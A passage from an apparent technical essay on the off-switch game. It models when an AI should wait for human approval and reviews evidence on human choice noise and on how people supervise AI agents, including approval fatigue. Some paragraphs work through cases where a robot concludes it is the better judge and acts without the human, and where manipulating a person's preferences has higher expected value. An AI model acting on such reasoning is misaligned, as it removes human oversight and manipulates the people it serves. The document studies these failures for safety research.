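Rational inattention differs from random utility in two further ways. Duplicate buttons don't affect the human's choice between outcomes, because she knows in advance that they do the same thing. And adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, since it may prompt her to look at something she would otherwise have ignored. Matějka and McKay show that no random utility model allows this. Like soft-max, though, rational inattention is a poor model of the toddler, because it predicts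 better accuracy when more is at stake, and a toddler can't come to understand traffic by concentrating harder. In the theory, multiplying the stakes by ten has the same effect as cutting the penalty on acquiring information to a tenth.

### Learning from people with the wrong model

The robot's belief about U often comes from the human's earlier choices. Inferring what people want from what they do, called inverse reinforcement learning or reward inference, requires assuming a choice rule. Assuming the wrong form of error can therefore distort μ and σ as well as the value of waiting.

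The mildest mistake is to use soft-max with the wrong amount of noise. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this only rescales the inferred reward. If the human's true β is 5 and the robot assumes 1, the robot infers that a sale worth 10 is worth 2. In the off-switch game, U, β and Δ all shrink by the same factor, so Δ keeps its sign. The mistake can still change the robot's decision when Δ is compared with a quantity that doesn't shrink. In the car sale, the true Δ is 2.81, but this robot calculates 0.56. If each question lowers the human's utility by 1, the robot will not ask, although it should.

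Errors in the shape of the choice rule do more damage. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the soft-max model tolerates, assuming unlimited data. If the goal is to rank all possible policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong β. If the goal is only to identify the best policies, it works for any human who gives every action some probability and the best action the highest. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no misspecification, even for this weaker goal.

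So a soft-max robot that learns from a human with a constant error rate below 50% will infer the right sign for U but the wrong size. If she is right 95% of the time about every act, the robot infers that every good act is worth 2.94β and every bad one −2.94β. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives an example of the same problem. People nearly always prefer a text without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice, so a soft-max model treats the two improvements as equally important.

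Assuming soft-max error can remove the robot's reason to defer. Suppose 99% of its proposals are worth +1 and 1% are worth −100, and the human judges both kinds correctly 95% of the time. Acting alone is worth −0.01 on average, and waiting for her answer is worth 0.89. But because she is equally accurate on both kinds, a robot that assumes soft-max error believes they differ only in sign. Since 99% of its proposals are good and she is right only 95% of the time, it concludes that it is the better judge and acts without her.

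With more than two options, even the sign may be wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example of four responses with choice frequencies that no soft-max model can produce. People choose about evenly between the first two, but they prefer the second to the fourth 98% of the time and the first to the fourth only 13% of the time. The paper groups the responses into two pairs. A measure computed from the true choices favours the first pair, but the best-fitting soft-max rewards are higher on average for the second.

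How much a small modelling error matters depends on where it falls. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small departure from the assumed model can make the inferred reward badly wrong if an adversary tailors the departure to the observed data. They consider such a departure unlikely in practice. They also proved that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the divergence between the true and assumed choice rules. In their tests on simple grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including one with real human demonstrations, small divergences did not produce large errors.

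That bound requires both choice rules to be strongly log-concave, which roughly means that raising a reward cannot make an action first less likely and then more likely. A human with a constant error rate violates this condition because her probability of approval jumps from q to 1 − q at U = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so her answers carry no information about the size of U. Even for a soft-max human, the guarantee weakens at high stakes, where nearly all her answers are the same. Hong and colleagues' optimism therefore doesn't extend to the errors that matter most in the toddler example.

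Experiments with other kinds of misspecification are less reassuring. In *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming soft-max led to far worse inference than modelling the irrationalities correctly. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) tested algorithms that assume soft-max on simulated people whose choice probabilities were linear in the rewards. Most of the algorithms did significantly worse than when their assumption was right, while one that uses only the sign of each preference was hardly affected. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of people will be entirely free of misspecification outside very narrow domains, so the practical issue is how much a method can tolerate.

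Work from 2026 mostly keeps soft-max and makes it more flexible. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each annotator a separate noise level, and notes the limits of using a single number across contexts. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the noise level between comparisons, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. For the toddler, this would mean a small β for snacks and a very large one for traffic. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) explains part of soft-max's appeal. The paper's general guarantees for recovering rewards require the person's choices to give some indication of how she values the inferior options, which soft-max ensures. But the paper observes that a perfectly soft-max person would have to know the value of every action exactly, which is an odd assumption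 about someone of limited rationality.

The flexible models need more than ordinary choice data. According to *CleanRM* (2026), error rates that vary from case to case generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone, so its method also uses a few answers known to be correct. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends observing people on tasks whose rewards are already known. An off-switch robot could do the equivalent by mixing in simulated proposals with known values, at both low and high stakes. If the human made no errors on 60 high-stakes proposals, an analyst could be fairly confident that the human's error rate at high stakes was below 5%, because a 5% error rate would produce no errors in 60 proposals less than 5% of the time.

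### The forms side by side

In the table, m is the absolute value of μ, s² = σ² + τ² and z = m/s. The car sale column uses β = 5, or the equivalent accuracy of 88.1%. The fourth row also uses a floor of 5%.

| Form | What it assumes about the human | Δ if the robot is certain of U | Δ if the robot is uncertain | Car sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-max error | Errs less as the stakes grow | Negative, by at most 0.278β | Positive for a Gaussian belief if σ² > 2βm | +2.81 |
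| Gaussian error | Errs less as the stakes grow, and improves faster | Negative, by at most 0.17τ | Positive for a Gaussian belief if σ²/s² > zΦ(−z)/φ(z) | +2.81 |
| Constant error rate q | Errs equally often at all stakes | Negative, by q times the stakes, with no bound | Positive if the stakes-weighted chance that the robot's best guess is wrong exceeds q | +2.81 |
| Soft-max with a floor of q | Errs less as the stakes grow, but never less than q | Negative, with no bound | (1 − 2q)Δ(soft-max) − qm | +2.43 |
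| Control costs | Knows U and pays to avoid slips | Negative, by at most 0.693β | Δ(payoff) − β ln 2 | +1.17 |
| Rational inattention, shared belief | Pays to learn U and chooses her attention optimally | Zero | Never negative | +1.27 |
| Rational inattention, better-informed robot | The same, but lacks information that the robot has | Zero or negative, by up to the full stakes plus the cost of attention | Either sign | −2.27 if the robot knows the sale is good |

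## Look for evidence on whether people's noise is preference or mistake

A record of approvals and vetoes, however long, cannot show whether the noise in the human's choices reflects her preferences or her mistakes. Experiments can help if they collect more than choices and the analyst makes some assumption about what people want. The evidence so far suggests that the noise is usually a mixture of both, and that inattention explains much of it when people supervise AI agents.

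### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. Observing her more doesn't help to tell which pair is hers, since this result already assumes an observer who can predict everything she will do.

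A soft-max planner with reward U and a rational planner with reward U + ε produce the same vetoes, so vetoes alone can't show whether ε is a mistake or part of the human's preferences.

One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and they show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any:

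- She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does.
- She is perfectly irrational and hates exactly what she does.

Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, with the signs of both the reward and the planner reversed. They argue but do not prove that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, because a sensible one has to record how strong each bias is in each situation.

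To get around this, they add *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they err, which nobody can learn from behaviour alone. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls against Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but for different reasons, and an observer who could follow her reasoning would know what she wanted.

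A robot that mistakes the human's real preferences for errors has a reason to take decisions away from her, while one that treats everything she chooses as a real preference may gain by manipulating her. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10, and the robot could instead make her want something that is easy to supply. Even if the robot thinks there is only a 5% chance that the new wish is genuine, manipulation has the higher expected value once satisfying the wish would be worth more than 200 if genuine.

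The tests below each rely on some normative assumption, for example that nobody wants less money.

| Test | If the noise is a private payoff | If the noise is a mistake | When the test fails to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question much later | Answers vary with her circumstances | Answers vary with her slips | Always |
| Repeat it at once | Same answer, if her reasons last | New slips give new answers | A misunderstanding lasts too |
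| Offer a plainly worse option | She never picks it | She sometimes picks it | The option is so bad that nobody slips |
| Let her revise | She keeps her answer | She corrects it | Her reasons have changed, or she wants to please |
| Give her more time | No change | Fewer errors | The options are equally good |
| Raise the stakes | Less noise, if her private reasons stay the same size | Less noise, if she takes more care | Always, without further assumptions |
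| Time her answers | Faster when the options feel further apart | The same | Always |

### Asking the same question again

Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between pairs of lotteries. In one part, each question came up several times, with other questions in between and no warning. In a later part, each question came up three times in a row, and the students knew this from the instructions. They saw no results until the end, so they couldn't learn from varying their answers. Only one randomly chosen round from these two parts counted for payment, so they couldn't build a portfolio of bets.

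When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students answered at least one question inconsistently, and 71% did so even when the repeats were announced and immediate. A passing mood, or a misjudgement that the student doesn't reconsider, should last longer than the few seconds between immediate repeats. Either could explain the 23% of students who varied their answers only when the repeats were far apart, but not easily the 61% who varied them in both parts. Random slips of the finger don't explain the 61% either, because slips should also have affected the easy questions, where almost nobody varied.

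Two coders classified the explanations of 52 students who had varied their answers in immediate repeats. They found that 41 had done so deliberately, six had changed their minds and none described a mistake. Of all the students, 29% paid 5 cents at least once to have a computer flip a coin for them. Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay for that, even if their utility function changed from day to day.

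Deliberate mixing fits neither reading of ε. In the theory Agranov and Ortoleva favour, a person has several utility functions and hedges between them. To simplify, suppose the human judges an option by the lower of two scores. Selling the car scores 10 for money and 4 for convenience, and keeping it scores 4 and 10. She values either option at 4, but she values a coin flip between them at 7, because it averages 7 on both scores. If she mixes this way, waiting for her is worth 3 more than picking either option for her. But a robot that knew this could flip the coin itself, so her mixing alone would not give it a reason to wait.

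A deliberate choice can also be a mistake. One student wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens". Mixing two lotteries only averages their chances of a high prize, so the student may have misunderstood.

Later studies disagree about how common deliberate mixing is. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the persistent variation and found that it was related not to task difficulty or mental load but to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of their extreme outcomes. Adeney designed an experiment to separate the main explanations of why people choose mixtures, and found that ordinary stochastic choice explained most of the data and a taste for mixing explained only a little.

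Agranov and Ortoleva also note that their results don't rule out a random utility model in which the disturbance is redrawn at every repeat. In the off-switch game, such a disturbance would most naturally be a payoff from the button, since the value of selling a car does not change every few seconds.

### Plainly worse options

If ε reflects changes in the human's taste for risk, she will never choose an option that sometimes pays less than another and never pays more. Agranov and Ortoleva included three questions that offered such an option. In one, students chose between 17 tokens for certain and an even chance of 17 or 18 tokens (a token was worth 5 cents). Only 6% answered inconsistently when this question was repeated far apart, and at most 1% did so on the other two. On the four questions without an obvious winner, 39% to 51% did.

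Whether the noise is preference or mistake, one soft-max rule cannot easily fit both kinds of question. If all the students cared only about expected value and had the same β, both kinds should give similar estimates of β. In the 17-token question, the options differ by 0.5 tokens and 6% of students were inconsistent over three answers, which implies an error rate of about 2% and a β of about 0.13 tokens. In one of the hard questions, the options differ by 7.25 tokens and 39% of students were inconsistent, which implies a β of about 4.2 tokens. Attitudes to risk might explain part of the gap, but Agranov and Ortoleva found that differences in estimated expected utility could not account for it. β therefore probably differs between acts that are plainly bad and acts that involve a trade-off.

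People do pick worse options when it is hard to see that they are worse. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used pairs of lotteries that had misled people in earlier experiments. Most of their 110 subjects had agreed that they would always want the better lottery in such a pair, but 85% of those who agreed then picked the worse one at least once. Private payoffs do not easily explain this.

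### Second thoughts

In their main test, Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise. They first offered subjects six rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule was to pick the better lottery when one is better whatever happens, and another was to give the same answer whenever the same two lotteries come up. Subjects could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted each rule, but about 10% accepted the opposite rules, which the experimenters included to catch people who would agree to anything.

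The subjects then made 33 lottery choices. Whenever a choice broke a rule they had accepted, the experimenters showed them the conflict and let them change the choice, drop the rule or leave both as they were. They changed the choice in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left both unchanged in 37%. Someone with a good private reason for a choice should keep the choice and drop the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistakes because they assume that people judge what they want better once they see the conflict. They call the 37% a puzzle and do not claim that violations of these rules are mistakes in general.

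Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure for hypothetical retirement investments. They surveyed 596 students, showed them any inconsistent choices and let them reconsider. On average, the students' new choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms tested.

Both studies probably overstate how much of people's noise would be mistakes in an off-switch problem. A laboratory lottery is almost unconnected to the rest of a person's life, so it leaves little room for private reasons like the sister who wants to borrow the car.

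### More time and higher stakes

More time should reduce mistakes but not change private payoffs. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) studied the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often because a similar but worse option, the decoy, is offered with it. Their subjects could submit a fast choice and then revise it. The fast choices favoured the option similar to the decoy, but revisions removed most of the effect, which fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. It remained large only when the two main options were equally good, which is also when the choice has the least effect on the robot's payoff.

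Changing the stakes is less informative, because if the disturbance has a fixed size, higher stakes make choices more predictable whether the noise is preference or mistake. But an experiment with stakes can test whether the size is fixed. Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 students one of their hard questions three times in a row, with payments ten times as large as in the main experiment, and 13 answered inconsistently. In the main experiment, 45% had answered the same question inconsistently, which implies an error rate of about 18% if everyone is alike. Under soft-max with a fixed β, ten times the stakes should have cut the error rate to less than one in a million.

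The sample was only 26 people from a different university, but a drop of that size would still be visible. The result fits a constant error rate, a private taste for risk whose effect grows with the sums involved, or deliberate hedging. The experiment counts against soft-max with a fixed β, but it doesn't favour either preference or mistake as the source of the noise.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option seems much better to them than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses this to infer which option a person prefers without assuming a particular distribution for the noise.

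Let v be how much better approving feels than vetoing at the moment of choice, and suppose that a larger |v| always means a faster answer. If approvals are at least as frequent as vetoes among the answers given within any time limit, then Pr(v > x) is at least Pr(v < −x) for every positive x. Since

E[v] = ∫₀^∞ [Pr(v > x) − Pr(v < −x)] dx,

the average of v cannot be negative. If ε has mean zero, U cannot be negative either.

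The method handles the kind of example that makes unrestricted QRE untestable. In the earlier example, the human vetoes an act worth 1 nine times out of ten because switching off usually seems worth 2, and seems worth −18 the rest of the time. Her choices alone suggest that she prefers switching off. But her vetoes are slow, because the options feel only 1 apart, while her rare approvals are fast, because the options then feel 19 apart. Vetoes don't outnumber approvals among her fastest answers, so the test doesn't lead to that wrong conclusion.

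A robot could use response times to estimate the sign of U, but not to determine whether ε is preference or mistake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their condition for inferring preferences from response times holds in both standard random utility models, the economists' usual model of changing tastes, and standard drift-diffusion models, the psychologists' usual model of error. In a drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it is strong enough to act on, and sometimes reaches the wrong conclusion.

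Response times can still rule out particular kinds of error. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked students a hard question several times in a row, the students took a median of 7 seconds the first time and 2 seconds for each repeat, about the time it takes to move a mouse. That is too short for students who changed their answers to have weighed the evidence again and reached a different conclusion.

### Different people pooled into one

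Some apparent noise arises because the analyst has combined people or situations that differ. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data the system learns from, such as who the person is, what day it is or which criterion they applied. Hidden context is the closest practical case to Harsanyi's private types, but the differences need not be small, so the purification theorem adds nothing.

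Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that asks students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 by reading it, while the other 20% gain 20. Showing it to everyone is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 on average. Asking first is worth 4, so Δ is 0.8.

A system that fits the soft-max rule to the pooled answers, 80% of which are refusals, infers that the information is worth −1.39β to everybody. It then treats the 20% who say yes as mistaken and calculates Δ = 0.2 × (−1.39β) = −0.28β, so it stops asking and never shows the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that each option wins. With two options, this is majority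 rule, which ignores how much each person gains or loses.

Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no label for which criterion was used. The method detected the conflict, and penalising answers with widely spread scores made the model much less likely to prefer answers that a user had tricked a chatbot into giving.

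A wide spread still does not show that people's interests differ, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also use hidden context to represent irrational noise, by adding a random Gaussian term to a fixed utility. An analyst can add the missing variable and see whether the answers become predictable, but must then decide whether that variable matters to welfare. Income matters in the Pell Grant example. Knowing how many questions a tired user has already answered would also make her errors more predictable, but they would be no better for her.

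### People who approve the actions of AI agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports direct data on a situation close to the off-switch game, in which an AI agent proposes an action and a person allows or stops it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment.

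Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it was comparing people with an automated check that it wanted to make the default. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects.

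No value of β fits these numbers if the testers knew what the commands would do. A soft-max human approves an act with negative U less than half the time, and the testers approved the dangerous commands 86% of the time. A constant error rate doesn't fit either, because people approve nearly everything, good or bad. It is better to use separate probabilities, r₊ for approving a good act and r₋ for stopping a bad one. r₊ is about 97% if all the refusals in ordinary use are mistakes, and r₋ was 13.6% in the experiment.

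By the earlier condition, waiting beats acting if r₋L exceeds (1 − r₊)G, so with these numbers the expected loss L from bad acts must be more than about 22% of the expected gain G from good ones. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and loses 500, while each of the others gains 1:

| Who decides | r₋ | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, whole-session average | 13.6% | +0.038 |
| Tester, early in the session | 17% | +0.055 |
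| Tester, after 50 or more requests | 5% | −0.005 |
| Soft-max human with the same 97% approval of good acts | nearly 100% | +0.470 |

The soft-max human in the last row has a β of about 0.29, so she refuses 3% of acts worth 1. An analyst who estimated β from routine requests would therefore overstate the incentive about twelvefold.

The negative value of Δ comes entirely from the refusals. A human who approved everything she didn't read and correctly judged everything she did read would never block a good act, so Δ would be small but positive. Δ would also stay positive, even late in the session, if the 3% of refusals had good private reasons. The missed dangers mainly determine how much the robot can gain by asking, but it can lose by asking only if some of the refusals are mistakes.

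Δ also depends on the robot's own information. Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, the testers stopped six. If the robot already has such a check, and the check never blocks good commands, the remaining L in the example is about 0.055 and r₋ is about 5%, so Δ falls to −0.027.

Human supervisors appear to have done better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action allowed 94% of the required actions and 40% of those that went beyond the request. If we treat all seven as unwanted, r₋ is about 60%, and the robot should wait if L is more than about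 10% of G.

But some of those seven actions may have been welcome, so Yan's results leave more room for private payoffs. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip. Among people who had set their own standing rules, Yan found 56 cases in which someone had to decide during the session on an action similar to one they had earlier answered with "never". They approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have found the actual offer more attractive than the hypothetical one, or they may have clicked without much thought. Yan says the study cannot show which.

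These data show little sign that errors fall as the stakes rise. In the group that decided on every action, 12 of 34 people allowed a $12 insurance policy they had not asked for, and 11 of 34 allowed a $25 lounge pass. If both purchases were worthless, β would have to be about $20 for the insurance and $34 for the pass. This is weak evidence, since the two products differ in more than price and no real money was at stake. A fixed β of $20 also predicts seven or eight approvals of the pass, which is too close to the observed 11 to rule out with only 34 people.

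How hard the problem is to see probably matters more. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents working on programming tasks. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but missed hidden defects because they never produced evidence of them. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. These people wanted working code and believed they had it, so the error reading clearly fits.

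Fatigue is harder to classify. A tired user who approves without reading may be sensibly accepting a small risk to save time. Her tiredness is then a private payoff from answering, which makes asking less attractive without changing what the command is worth. Anthropic's data from real use suggest that this choice often turns out badly. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

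Until better data exist, an analyst modelling this kind of supervision should estimate r₊ and r₋ separately, let r₋ fall as the number of recent requests rises, and not assume that high stakes will make people careful.

### When part of the noise is welfare

When a share κ of the variance of a Gaussian disturbance counts as welfare, the incentive behind the earlier condition for waiting is, with s² = σ² + τ²,

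Δ(κ) = ((σ² + κτ²)/s)φ(μ/s) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/s).

This is a straight line in κ, from its value under the error reading at κ = 0 to its value under the payoff reading at κ = 1. The table gives Δ for μ = 1 and τ = 2.

| Share of ε's variance that is welfare (κ) | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.309 | −0.166 | +0.168 |
| 25% | −0.133 | −0.004 | +0.301 |
| 50% | +0.044 | +0.157 | +0.433 |
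| 75% | +0.220 | +0.318 | +0.566 |
| 100% | +0.396 | +0.480 | +0.698 |

If each question costs c, the robot should ask when

κ > (c − Δ(error))/(Δ(payoff) − Δ(error)).

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 58% if the robot is certain of U and 41% if σ = 1. If σ = 2, the robot should ask regardless of κ.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's results give a rough range for κ. The estimate is 13% if only the violations where people dropped the rule count as real preferences, and 50% if the conflicts they left unresolved count too. These are shares of violations, not of variance, and they come from lottery questions chosen to produce violations. Ignoring any downside to asking, Δ goes from −0.217 to +0.044 over that range for the robot that is certain of U, and from −0.082 to +0.157 for the robot with σ = 1. Δ changes sign for both robots, so the evidence doesn't settle whether either should wait. The robot with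 σ = 2 should wait throughout the range if asking has no downside.

A designer can also estimate Δ without estimating κ. Let V be the act's true worth to the human, whatever part of ε that includes. For a robot that would otherwise act,

Δ = −Pr(veto) × E[V | veto],

because waiting changes the outcome only when she says no. The designer can take a sample of vetoes, show people what the act would have done, and ask whether they still object and how strongly. If the vetoed acts would have been harmful on average, waiting was worthwhile. For a robot that would otherwise shut down, the designer should review approvals instead.

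For the sale known to be worth 10, with β = 5, the earlier threshold of 65% means that about two in three vetoes must prove justified. The review depends on the normative assumption, which Nielsen and Rehbeck also made, that people judge their own interests better once they have seen the facts and had time to think. A longer record of vetoes could not confirm this assumption.
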